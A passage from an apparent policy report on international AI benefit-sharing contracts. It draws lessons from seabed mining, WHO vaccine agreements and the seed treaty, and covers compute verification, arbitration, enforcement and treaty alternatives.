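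According to ITLOS (2026), NORI was asked, among other things, whether it had shared exploration data with anyone outside its contract. TMC USA would presumably save years of survey work if it could use NORI's data. NORI had already objected that the Authority's Secretary-General had no power to supervise contractors. An AI regime could prevent that objection by stating in its founding agreement who may investigate a company.

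NORI sued the Authority in June 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this and a parallel claim by the Tongan-sponsored company as the first contentious cases before the ITLOS chamber. On 18 July the chamber let the Authority continue its inquiry but ordered it to follow due process and explain its questions, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026).

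NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July. On 20 July, with the inquiry still open, the Council extended it for five years because NORI had met the criteria for renewal. ICAS notes that the Authority had argued in court that it had not found either company in breach. The Metals Company could therefore remain in the international system while it tried to leave.

The American process has moved faster. NOAA found the company's application substantially compliant in March and had certified an exploration application by September. Conservation groups sued over that certification, arguing that NOAA had not released the documents needed for public review (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on the exploration licence and mining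 permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

Others have followed, including Deep Sea Minerals, another Canadian company, which applied for an American exploration licence in March though it had never had a contract with the Authority. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its application fully compliant.

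### When the leading home state stays outside

The American permits give the companies a better alternative to contracts with the Authority. The Authority can threaten to end NORI's contract, but the threat matters less if TMC USA can mine the same area. The Authority has even less leverage over Deep Sea Minerals. *Another Nail in the Coffin of Multilateralism?* (Andreotti, 2026) points out that this company has no contract for the Authority to suspend and no sponsoring state to answer for it.

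The Metals Company still had reasons to renew its contract. A later American president could reverse the policy, and the Convention forbids members to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the Authority's system. Refiners in member countries might therefore be unable to buy the minerals. An international contract can keep some of its value without the leading home state if the members control something else the company needs.

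In this case, member states control many of the suppliers. American law requires applicants to show that they will have the technology to explore. UiT's *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* finds that most of the applicants' proposed partners come from member states. One applicant listed four suitable ships, which fly the flags of the Bahamas, the Cook Islands and New Zealand. Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company, has agreed to supply TMC USA's mining equipment.

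The Convention obliges members to make sure that their nationals, and foreign companies those nationals effectively control, follow its seabed rules. On this reading, Canada should restrain The Metals Company's American subsidiary. But most members have not begun to write the duty into their laws. Andreotti thinks they are unlikely to sue one another over it, and notes that Japan has signed a memorandum with the United States on cooperation in seabed mining.

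An AI regime without the United States could try to act through chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but the seabed case makes this look even less promising. Most of the Convention's members have not acted against suppliers, even though New Zealand, for example, has far less at stake in a few survey ships than Taiwan has in American military protection.

Two problems in the seabed case were avoidable. The Authority's contracts were with subsidiaries, so the parent company could apply elsewhere through another subsidiary that had no contract with the Authority. An AI contract should bind the parent. The Authority also let a company explore for 15 years but did not finish the rules the company needed to start mining. UiT doubts that finished rules would have changed US policy. That is probably right, but finished rules would have made the company's existing contract more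 valuable.

### The American withdrawal from WHO

The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. Its withdrawal did not end the influenza contracts, because no state is a party to them and the model SMTA2 does not require a company's home state to belong to WHO. No manufacturer appears to have cancelled its contract over the withdrawal, and in its 2026 figures WHO still counts about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production as secured.

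This is modest evidence that contracts can outlast a state's membership. Of the fourteen listed vaccine contracts, only MedImmune's is with an American company, and its parent is the British company AstraZeneca. Sanofi and Seqirus are based outside the United States but make influenza vaccine in Pennsylvania and North Carolina. No pandemic has yet tested whether the American government would let any of the three ship doses abroad.

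A member state can still delay deliveries. In September 2009 the United States promised WHO a tenth of its pandemic influenza vaccine, but when production fell behind in October, it decided to vaccinate Americans at high risk first. The state where the factory stands may also matter more than the one where the company has its headquarters. For AI, the location of data centres therefore matters as well as the nationality of the developer.

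The larger danger to the influenza contracts is that manufacturers could get viruses from the United States instead of through WHO's network. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta has long been one of WHO's main influenza laboratories and prepares candidate vaccine viruses. If the CDC supplied viruses outside the network, American manufacturers would have less reason to sign or renew an SMTA2. The CDC's separate agreements with other countries for pathogen samples would make this easier. As with the seabed, the United States could offer companies what an international body offers, without asking them to share anything.

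### Where governments stand on AI

*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But none of the main international initiatives would require companies to share benefits.

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries to apply the rules (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to negotiate it.

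The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic level of compute (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Nigeria had made a similar proposal for Africa in October (Whitehead, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*, 2026).

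These pools could receive and manage the compute that companies owe under a contract. The agency could not put pressure on frontier developers by withholding this compute, because they already have far more processors than the pools. Some pools would also depend on American consent, since buyers in Brazil and Indonesia now need licences for advanced chips.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to involving companies directly. French President Emmanuel Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies had signed it by the time of the Bridgetown summit. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first signatories, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not. The signatories promised outside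 testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but they accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic thus signed an international document that their own government had not. This is encouraging, though the promises require little of them. Macron wants to make agreement to the call's principles a condition of market access, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said the power to switch off a foreign model in an emergency should be "a condition of the sale". Both ideas use control over market access for safety. A regime could add benefit-sharing later, but it might lose signatories that had agreed only to testing.

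The American government has so far opposed international control of AI, which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected at the UN Security Council in September 2025. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. China, which voted for them, had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, possibly based in Shanghai, and offered to share its experience and technology with developing countries. But it has not offered to let an international agency claim part of its companies' output.

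### What the United States could gain

The most practical benefit for the United States would be the contract's promise against double charging. Members of the regime would all give up their separate benefit-sharing charges at once, so the United States would not have to fight them country by country, as it has with digital taxes.

A contract could also spread American technology. The Trump administration has promoted exports of complete American AI systems since July 2025, and Chinese open-weight models are strong competitors in poorer countries because they are free to download. Discounts and reserved compute would introduce more schools and ministries to American models. But the United States can already subsidise such exports and choose which countries benefit. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares this kind of sharing to foreign aid, which rival powers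 use to gain influence.

Washington would value Chinese restraint more, but a benefit-sharing contract would provide little of it. Chinese developers would have to pay the same charges as American ones, so they would gain no cost advantage, but they could still train any model they liked unless the contract also included safety duties. Legitimacy would attract Washington even less, since it has just left the WHO.

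The direct cost to the American budget would be small. If five developers each paid $600 million a year and deducted the payments from profits taxed at 21%, the Treasury would lose $630 million a year. The bigger objections are political. The government would give up some freedom to use chips and models in separate deals with other countries, and an agency would learn how much compute the leading American companies have. Security officials would also worry about a promise to keep supplying foreigners in a crisis.

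Offering the United States easier terms may not be enough to secure its consent. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea would originally have required seabed mining companies to transfer technology to the International Seabed Authority's own mining company. States removed that duty in 1994, largely to satisfy the United States and other industrialised countries, but the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, has still not approved the Convention. A president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it.

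### What China could gain

China would gain most if signing gave its developers more compute, but the United States would first have to relax export controls it has just tightened. China could also present itself as the defender of poorer countries, particularly if the United States refused to sign. It has taken a similar approach to seabed mining, where it sponsors more exploration contracts than any other state and publicly supports the International Seabed Authority against unilateral mining.

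China has reasons to refuse as well. It often negotiates as a developing country and may expect to receive benefits instead of paying for them. An auditor's figures on its companies' chips would show how well they had evaded American export controls. Many of its best models are also free to download, so China could argue that its companies already share enough.

Neither country is likely to bind its companies while the other's remain free. The agreement could address this by taking effect only when both had joined, but either could then block it by staying out. Other states could start a regime earlier with small payments on local sales, which do not require either country's help. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India as a possible leader because of its large market, which was OpenAI's second largest in 2025.

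### A smaller promise from the home state

A home state that won't join might still promise not to interfere. It could issue a standing export licence for benefits due under the contract, so that companies would not need permission for each delivery during an emergency. One possible wording for such a promise is:

> The home state shall allow its companies to deliver the benefits they owe. If it blocks a delivery for national security reasons, it shall provide a benefit of equal value within 30 days.

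The second sentence would let the state keep control of a dangerous model while still owing the recipients something. A government would find this easier to accept than a duty to make its companies sign. It would still be hard to enforce against a large power, so the agency should hold enough money to buy replacement compute for the first few weeks of an emergency. Renting 10,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $22 million at $3 per chip per hour.

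## Detecting and answering a breach

An agency that suspects a company of breaking its contract has to find evidence, prove the breach, try to make the company perform, and cut off its supply if that fails. Speed matters most for emergency compute, because if the duty to provide it lasts 90 days, a company can avoid the whole duty by stalling for three months.

### Evidence for each promise

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | How a company could hide it |
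|---|---|---|
| Payments on revenue | Audited accounts that don't match the payments | Record AI sales as advertising or other services |
| Discounted model access | Usage meters, invoices and test scores | Give recipients a slower or weaker model |
| Reserved compute | Chips that do not become available on request | Free them only for tests it knows about |
| No supply to companies that have not signed | Rental records, or chips missing from their registered site | Supply them through a shell company |

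To check payments, the agency needs the right to inspect invoices as well as audited accounts, because total revenue does not show how much of it came from AI.

A recipient of model access can see from its own meter how much it used and what it paid. To check quality, the agency could put the same questions to the model through a ministry's discounted account and an ordinary paid one. If 80% of the answers are right on the ordinary account and 75% on the ministry's, about 1,100 questions on each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

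The agency can test reserved compute before an emergency, which WHO cannot easily do with its share of future vaccine production. It could call for the chips without warning once a year and run a short job on them. Using 100,000 chips for six hours would cost about $1.8 million at $3 per chip-hour. A company that fails the test has time to fix the problem before anyone needs the chips.

The promise not to supply other developers is the hardest to check, because neither the company nor its customer has a reason to report a breach.

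### Registries, inspections and cloud records

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. These are the most relevant to a benefit-sharing contract:

| Tool | What it can show | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Data centres that a developer owns | Usable now |
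| Inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Undeclared sites, and use between visits | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Older chips and unreported sales | Near-term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chips whose secret key someone has copied | Near-term for software versions |
| On-chip meters | How much computing a chip has done | No working prototype | Needs research |
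| Renewable licences | Whether a chip still has permission to run | No version secure against a determined state | Needs research |

Cloud providers' billing records cover chip-hours, chip type and network use. In cooperative settings, software can use this data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, though Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. For a benefit-sharing contract, identifying the customer matters more. Providers would have to check who owns each customer and compare records with one another, because a developer could split its orders among several providers.

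Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say governments could start doing this immediately if they had access. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips were missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

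A chip registry would give each chip an identity and record every change of owner, much as WHO's online register records transfers of virus. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite work by Epoch AI that used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million.

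Satellites can find large undeclared data centres but would miss most breaches of this kind. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed every smaller one. The sample clause in the section on writing the contract caps supply to unsigned developers at $10 million a year, which would rent only about 380 chips. A site of that size looks like an ordinary commercial building from above, but the rental would appear in a cloud provider's bills.

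Registries can also be combined with location checks. Several servers each send a chip a coded message, and the delay before each reply shows the farthest the chip can be from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

These surveys mostly consider treaties to prevent dangerous AI, where a government might hide a data centre from its rivals. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examine need years of research before anyone could rely on them against such a government. A benefit-sharing agency has an easier task because it deals with companies that have auditors, investors and thousands of employees, and it can get most of what it needs from existing records. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes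 to work well, so the contract should forbid companies from punishing staff who report a breach.

### Hardware licences that expire

A renewable hardware licence would let a regime keep some control over chips after selling them. A circuit in the chip would check for a digitally signed permission. When the permission expired, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new one. In one proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. Another would spread 10,000 small locks across the chip to make it hard to remove them all. These locks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

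The technology would come too late for a first contract. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If chip companies started now, the mechanisms would be in wide use some time between 2032 and 2034, and a five-year contract signed in 2027 would end in 2032.

The political problem may be harder. Whoever issues the licences could switch off data centres around the world, and few governments would leave that power to one country. Several governments could share the power, but Ansari finds that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. A company would also worry that a technical fault or a dispute between governments could stop its business.

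### Who can sue for the beneficiaries

The people who lose when a company breaks a benefit-sharing contract have usually not signed it. The 155 members of the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, a treaty on crop seeds adopted in 2001, have tried to solve this problem. Breeders who want seeds from the collections the treaty covers accept a standard contract with the gene bank that supplies them. Any payments go to an international fund for conserving and using crops, so the gene bank gains little by suing a breeder that fails to pay.

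The contract therefore names a third-party beneficiary, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which can enforce it without being a party. The *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* used by IPK, a German gene bank, lets the beneficiary demand information and samples from either side and start a dispute. An AI agency that signs the contract itself could sue without this arrangement, but it would need a similar role if developers signed with cloud providers or chip sellers instead.

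A breeder that sells a new variety containing the material must pay 0.77% of that variety's sales, but only if it restricts others from using the variety for research and breeding, for example with a patent. Otherwise payment is voluntary. The breeder can instead pay 0.5% of all its seed sales of that crop for ten years, whether or not the seed contains the material. This option is cheaper only if varieties that would incur the 0.77% charge make up more than about 65% of its sales of the crop.

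Companies have paid very little. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) shows that users had paid $824,680 by May 2025, or 2.2% of the fund's income, while governments had given 90%. Only six users had paid anything, and the Dutch seed company Nunhems had made 89% of all user payments. FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025) counts 116,763 contracts and more than 7 million samples, so users have paid an average of about $7 per contract.

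Most of this shortfall is probably lawful. Many recipients are researchers who sell nothing, and new varieties can take ten years or more to reach the market. Breeders can also avoid payment by leaving their varieties open to others. Some get seeds without the standard contract. ProSpecieRara, a Swiss group that conserves traditional crops, reports that companies receive between 20% and more than 50% of the samples of key crops that the US Department of Agriculture sends out, mostly without that contract. But breeders report their own sales, and gene banks do not have to track individual samples, so nobody knows how much breeders should have paid.

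FAO has had little to do as enforcer. Its *Report on the Operations of the Third Party Beneficiary* (2023) says FAO received no information about possible breaches between the treaty's sessions in 2022 and 2023. Its direct costs in 2023 were $5,832, essentially for hosting a server. FAO cannot take on liabilities above its $283,280 reserve for disputes, and a single arbitration against a large company could cost more than that.

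The first serious test may have come in November 2025, when ProSpecieRara (2025) and Oxfam asked FAO to start proceedings over patents held or sought by five companies, including Syngenta and Nunhems. The patents cover lettuce and spinach plants that resist a common disease, and according to the applications, the resistance comes from wild plants in the Dutch gene bank. The groups argue that the companies broke a promise not to claim rights that limit access to the material. The groups had good evidence because patent applications are public, but the earliest of these applications dates from 2010, 15 years before the request. The groups cannot bring a case themselves, and FAO does not appear to have announced one.

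Nunhems is both the fund's largest corporate payer and one of the accused companies, so a good payment record does not show that a company has kept its other promises.

Members have tried since 2013 to raise more money. Developing countries wanted every user to take out a subscription and pay on its sales generally, which would remove the need to prove that a particular seed led to a particular product. Many developed countries wanted to keep the option to pay for single samples. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) reports that talks in Lima ended without agreement. The chair proposed a revised contract with the rates left for the next session, but members only took note of it. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025), in *Seed Treaty*, report Morocco's complaint that the revised contract's clauses on withdrawal and disputes were not legally sound.

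At the same session, Morocco suggested that the treaty's secretariat collect information about contracts from gene banks and give it to members in confidence. Canada objected, and members deleted the clause. So the 2006 terms still apply, and members have no better way of checking them.

An AI agency might be as reluctant to sue as FAO has been, particularly if the company's home state helps to fund it. The contract could let others act instead:

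If the agency does not begin proceedings within 60 days of a written request from a recipient state, that state may bring the claim itself. Only one claim may proceed for each breach.

The second sentence would protect the company from defending the same case against fifty governments.

### How arbitration works

A company consents to arbitration by signing a contract that requires it. SMTA2 leaves the parties to agree on the conditions of arbitration, so a manufacturer in breach could argue about the rules before the case is heard. The seed contract's clause is better because the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) apply if the parties cannot agree, and these include a way to appoint arbitrators when one side refuses to cooperate.

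The agency can enforce an award through the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 members. The agency can take the award to a court in any member state where the company has assets. The court does not rehear the case and can refuse enforcement only on limited grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, an unfair procedure or a conflict with the country's public policy. If the company still does not pay, the court can seize its bank accounts or other property in that country.

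The United States and China apply the Convention only to awards made in other member states and to disputes they consider commercial. The contract should therefore name a member state as the legal seat of arbitration and describe the relationship as commercial. Even then, an American court would probably refuse to enforce an order to send compute abroad if complying would break American export law. It would be more likely to enforce an award of money. The contract should set the amount in advance, because the agency would struggle to prove how much harm the missing compute had caused.

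A company would have more trouble enforcing an award against the agency. WHO's immunity comes from a 1947 convention that also covers FAO and other specialised UN agencies. These agencies can waive their immunity, but a waiver does not let a court seize their property, so a company that wins an arbitration depends on the agency being willing to pay. The United States has not joined the convention. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2019, in a case against the International Finance Corporation, that international organisations generally have the same immunity in US courts as foreign governments, which can be sued over some commercial activities.

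FAO records its legal committee's view that the mediation rules for the seed contract would better protect FAO's immunity and limit its financial liability. The wider law on disputes involving international organisations is also unsettled. *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report* (2026) shows that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, was still discussing such disputes in April.

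For an AI developer, the main danger is a mistaken cut-off. The developer could lose billions of dollars in sales and then win an award that the agency cannot pay. Before signing, it would want a guarantee that a neutral tribunal will review any cut-off before it takes effect, and perhaps insurance or a guarantee from member states to cover an award.

### Why an award may come too late

ICC arbitrations that reached a final award in 2020 took 26 months on average. If a company refused to release its reserved chips for a 90-day emergency, the award would come about two years after the emergency ended. The agency could recover money, but the chips would not have been available to help patients during the emergency.

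ICC rules also provide for an emergency arbitrator, who normally issues an order within 15 days of receiving the file. Many companies would obey the order, because the same dispute would later go before a full tribunal. But some national courts may not enforce such an order, since it is temporary and the New York Convention was written for final awards.

For rented compute, the agency could avoid most of this delay by making the cloud provider a party to the contract. When WHO declared a pandemic, the provider would transfer the reserved chips directly to the agency and stop charging the developer for them. The developer could challenge the transfer afterwards. Developers that own their data centres would have to transfer the chips themselves.

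### How the power to cut off supply decays

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after someone detects a violation. In a benefit-sharing regime, the final response is to stop supplying the company, but the effect depends on what the company already has.

Suppose a company plans to double its compute every year, but the regime refuses it any more. After t years it has 1/2^t of the capacity it had planned, which is 71% after six months and 50% after twelve. The table shows the result for companies in different positions, assuming that hardware doesn't wear out and that rented compute stops at once.

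| Time since the cut-off | Owns all its chips | Owns all its chips and has six months' purchases in stock | Owns 60% and rents 40% | Rents everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Three months | 84% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Six months | 71% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| One year | 50% | 71% | 30% | 0% |
| Two years | 25% | 35% | 15% | 0% |

A company that owns its chips would still have 84% of its planned capacity at the end of a 90-day emergency. If it had also bought ahead of the cut-off, it would have lost nothing. The threat of a cut-off is therefore much better suited to long-running breaches, such as unpaid charges, than to a refusal to help in an emergency.

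The company's rate of growth matters too. If it doubled its compute only every two years, it would still have 71% of its planned capacity after a year. A regime would therefore lose much of its leverage over companies that own their chips if the industry stopped growing, though those companies would still have to replace equipment that wore out or became uneconomic.

### Whether states would carry it out

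The United States has shown that cutting off a company's supplies can work quickly. In April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE, which had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE needed American parts for nearly everything it made and said in May that its main operations had stopped. Its American suppliers also lost sales, and President Trump complained that too many jobs in China were being lost. The United States lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

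Most AI cases would be harder than ZTE's. ZTE was a foreign company that used up parts with every phone it sold, whereas a developer's chips last for years and the members' own hospitals and businesses may rely on its models. Because all members would benefit from a credible threat, each would be tempted to leave the burden of carrying it out to the others.

States could make this less likely by agreeing on the decision beforehand. Once a tribunal had confirmed a serious breach, supply would stop after 30 days unless members voted to continue it. Similarly, the WTO adopts dispute rulings unless every member agrees to reject them. A government that wanted to protect a company would have to win a vote rather than just delay one. But each member would still have to enforce the cut-off against its own chip sellers and cloud providers, and a large state could refuse.

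### Penalties, deposits and escrow

Smaller penalties are more believable because states lose less by imposing them. The agency could begin by giving the company notice and ten days to correct the problem, then charge a daily penalty. If the breach continued, members would refuse the company additional compute, then withdraw the capacity it uses for training, and cut off its services to the public last.

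A penalty also has to reflect the chance of detection. Suppose a company hides $5 billion of revenue from a 1% charge and saves $50 million. If auditors have a one-in-four chance of catching this, the company gains on average unless being caught costs it more than $200 million in total. Courts in some legal systems refuse to enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the interest they protect, so the agency may do better to improve its audits than to keep raising the fine.

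| Response | How soon it works | What recipients get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty | Often only after an award | Money | The company can dispute it for years |
| Deposit held by the agency | Within days | Money | The company may not trust the agency with it |
| Escrow | Within days or weeks | Money | Someone neutral must decide quickly |
| Transfer by the cloud provider | Within hours or days | Compute | Works only for rented chips |
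| Refusal of new chips | Over months | Nothing directly | Weak against a company with large stocks |
| Withdrawal of rented compute | At once | Nothing directly | Harms the company's customers |

With a deposit, the agency already has the money when a breach occurs. The company must start arbitration to get it back, so delay hurts the company instead of the recipients. With escrow, a bank or other third party holds the money and releases it when agreed conditions are met. This would suit an agency with legal immunity, because the company would not have to recover its money from the agency. An independent expert could decide within a week whether the company had made its reserved chips available.

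Money can only partly replace compute. If rental prices doubled in the emergency, a deposit based on the normal price would replace only half the reserved chips, and it would be of little use if nobody had chips to spare.

A deposit large enough to prevent default could also stop a company from signing. In the earlier worked example, access gave the company an advantage of $3 billion, but a trigger could leave it owing $8 billion. The company would then do better to default unless it also stood to lose a deposit of more than $5 billion. If tying up that much cash cost 5% a year, a five-year contract would cost an extra $1.25 billion. The expected cost of signing would rise from $2.1 billion to $3.35 billion, which is more than the $3 billion advantage, so the company would refuse.

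A bank guarantee would be cheaper. The bank would promise to pay the agency on demand and then recover the money from the company. At a fee of 1% a year, the guarantee would add $250 million to the company's costs over five years, and the company would still sign. But a bank would offer that rate only to a company it expected could repay $5 billion, which probably includes Google but not a developer that is still losing money.

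## Choosing between contracts and duties on states

A government that can cut off a developer's chips can usually pass laws too, so it may not need the developer to sign a contract. In most proposals for international AI governance, states promise one another to regulate their own companies. These proposals mainly concern safety measures such as testing, but a benefit-sharing regime could use the same methods. For example, members could require each state to collect 1% of its large developers' AI revenue for a common fund.

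### Proposals that bind states

**Jurisdictional certification.** *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. A state would pass if its laws met minimum standards and its regulators could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting chips to them. Similar systems exist in aviation, shipping and finance, where the Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

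In the stricter version of the plan, a state could get its certificate only by imposing these trade bans itself. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments that wanted to spare an offender would have to get the rules changed. But if one important market left, that could set off a chain of exits.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. The agreement is modelled on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that do not accept international safeguards face restrictions on nuclear imports. Only a few states would have to take an active part, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply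 chain. Nearly all of the chip trade would be unaffected, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

Belfield expects smuggling, and resentment from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He also concedes that the case for his plan would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute. This has partly happened. Developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability, but they still compete for chips.

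In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on the Windfall Clause, makes benefit-sharing a duty on states. Member states would also have to regulate their own frontier developers and keep chips and dangerous models away from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would have to pay for the sharing, and recipients would help to design it. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could take shared chips or model parameters and then leave the agreement. This risk is a reason to favour benefits that members can stop providing, such as rented compute.

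*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which developers training models above a compute threshold would have to pass audits. If public AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause.

The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would go much further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the common legal benchmark, and restrict research on better algorithms. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools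 for such a pause, including export controls, production caps and chips with built-in limits.

A contract would be a poor way to bring about a halt, because few developers would give up their main business in return for chips they could no longer use to train better models.

All of these proposals bind states, which would then regulate companies. They differ in what members would withhold and share, and in the parts they give the United States and China:

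| Proposal | What members would withhold | What they would share | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Markets and chips, from uncertified states | Safe AI technology and help with monitoring companies | A smaller group of states could start without waiting for both |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The most advanced chips, from uncertified states | Research and access, through the agency that sets the standards | The United States and its allies lead, probably without China at first |
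| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Chips, cloud compute and risky models, from non-members | Cheap model access, compute, training or cash | The United States and its allies lead, and China's membership is left open |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Permission to continue, from developers whose models are too risky | No specific benefits, though sharing could encourage states to join | Both must join |
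| Halting treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs, from everyone, and chips, from non-members | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Both lead |

The two treaties in the last rows need far more cooperation than exists today, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). But talks about incidents fall far short of a joint council with power over both countries' training runs.

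A treaty about sharing money would be easier to verify than one about safety. Ansari points out that several safety proposals depend on tools that are not ready, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained its model. Regulators could verify payments mostly from audited accounts and cloud bills.

### Companies whose governments stay outside

Certification treats every company in a country alike. Suppose the United States stays outside the regime, and three of its five leading developers are willing to share benefits. Members that require certification would have to shut out all five, because their home state has no qualifying law. With a contract, members could keep buying from the three and exclude only the two that refused. Those two would then lose customers to their rivals, giving them another reason to sign.

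For the same reason, an AI agency should not copy the seabed rule that a member state must sponsor each company. The rule would exclude willing companies based in states that do not join the regime.

A contract also makes it easier to treat companies equally. Under certification, governments could choose how to meet the common standards, so one developer might owe a tax while its foreign rival only had to train some engineers. An agency that offers every company the same contract avoids this problem. O'Keefe also worries that states will be lenient towards their own leading companies, which could still happen under a contract if a government has to cut off one of its own companies.

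Neither approach deals well with AI that governments build for themselves. A contract binds only the company that signs it. A treaty could cover government projects in principle, but Schwab and colleagues find that existing AI rules often exempt defence and national security.

### Speed

Companies can sign a contract before states have ratified a treaty, and treaties on AI have been slow. In 2023, Trager and colleagues hoped that states could agree on the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months of a summit. Three years later, no such organisation exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys the main international AI instruments and finds only one that is binding, apparently the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on AI. More than eighty states and organisations,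 including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, but it imposes no obligations on them.

Even a successful treaty can take years to work. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency got its model inspection agreement only thirteen years after its founding. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on AI governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis. A finished contract would be useful then, particularly if several companies had already signed it on condition that it take effect only once enough states had joined.

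Contracts take less time to agree than treaties, but an early signature achieves little until the regime has something it can withhold from companies. A home state that has decided to act also doesn't need contracts for speed, because a single government can act faster than any agency. Morrison Foerster reports that American officials filed the rule on remote access to chips for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

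### Changes of government and democratic control

States can usually leave a treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) found that the weapons and environmental treaties he studied mainly specify how a state may withdraw, not when the treaty has served its purpose. For an agreement that limits AI training, he recommends a notice period of four months, because an outsider could build a large data centre in about that time. Most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites had longer notice periods.

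A benefit-sharing treaty does not need such a quick exit, since an outsider that keeps its own money does not endanger members. Its notice period could match the 18 months in the sample contract, so a new government would have to wait as long as a company to leave.

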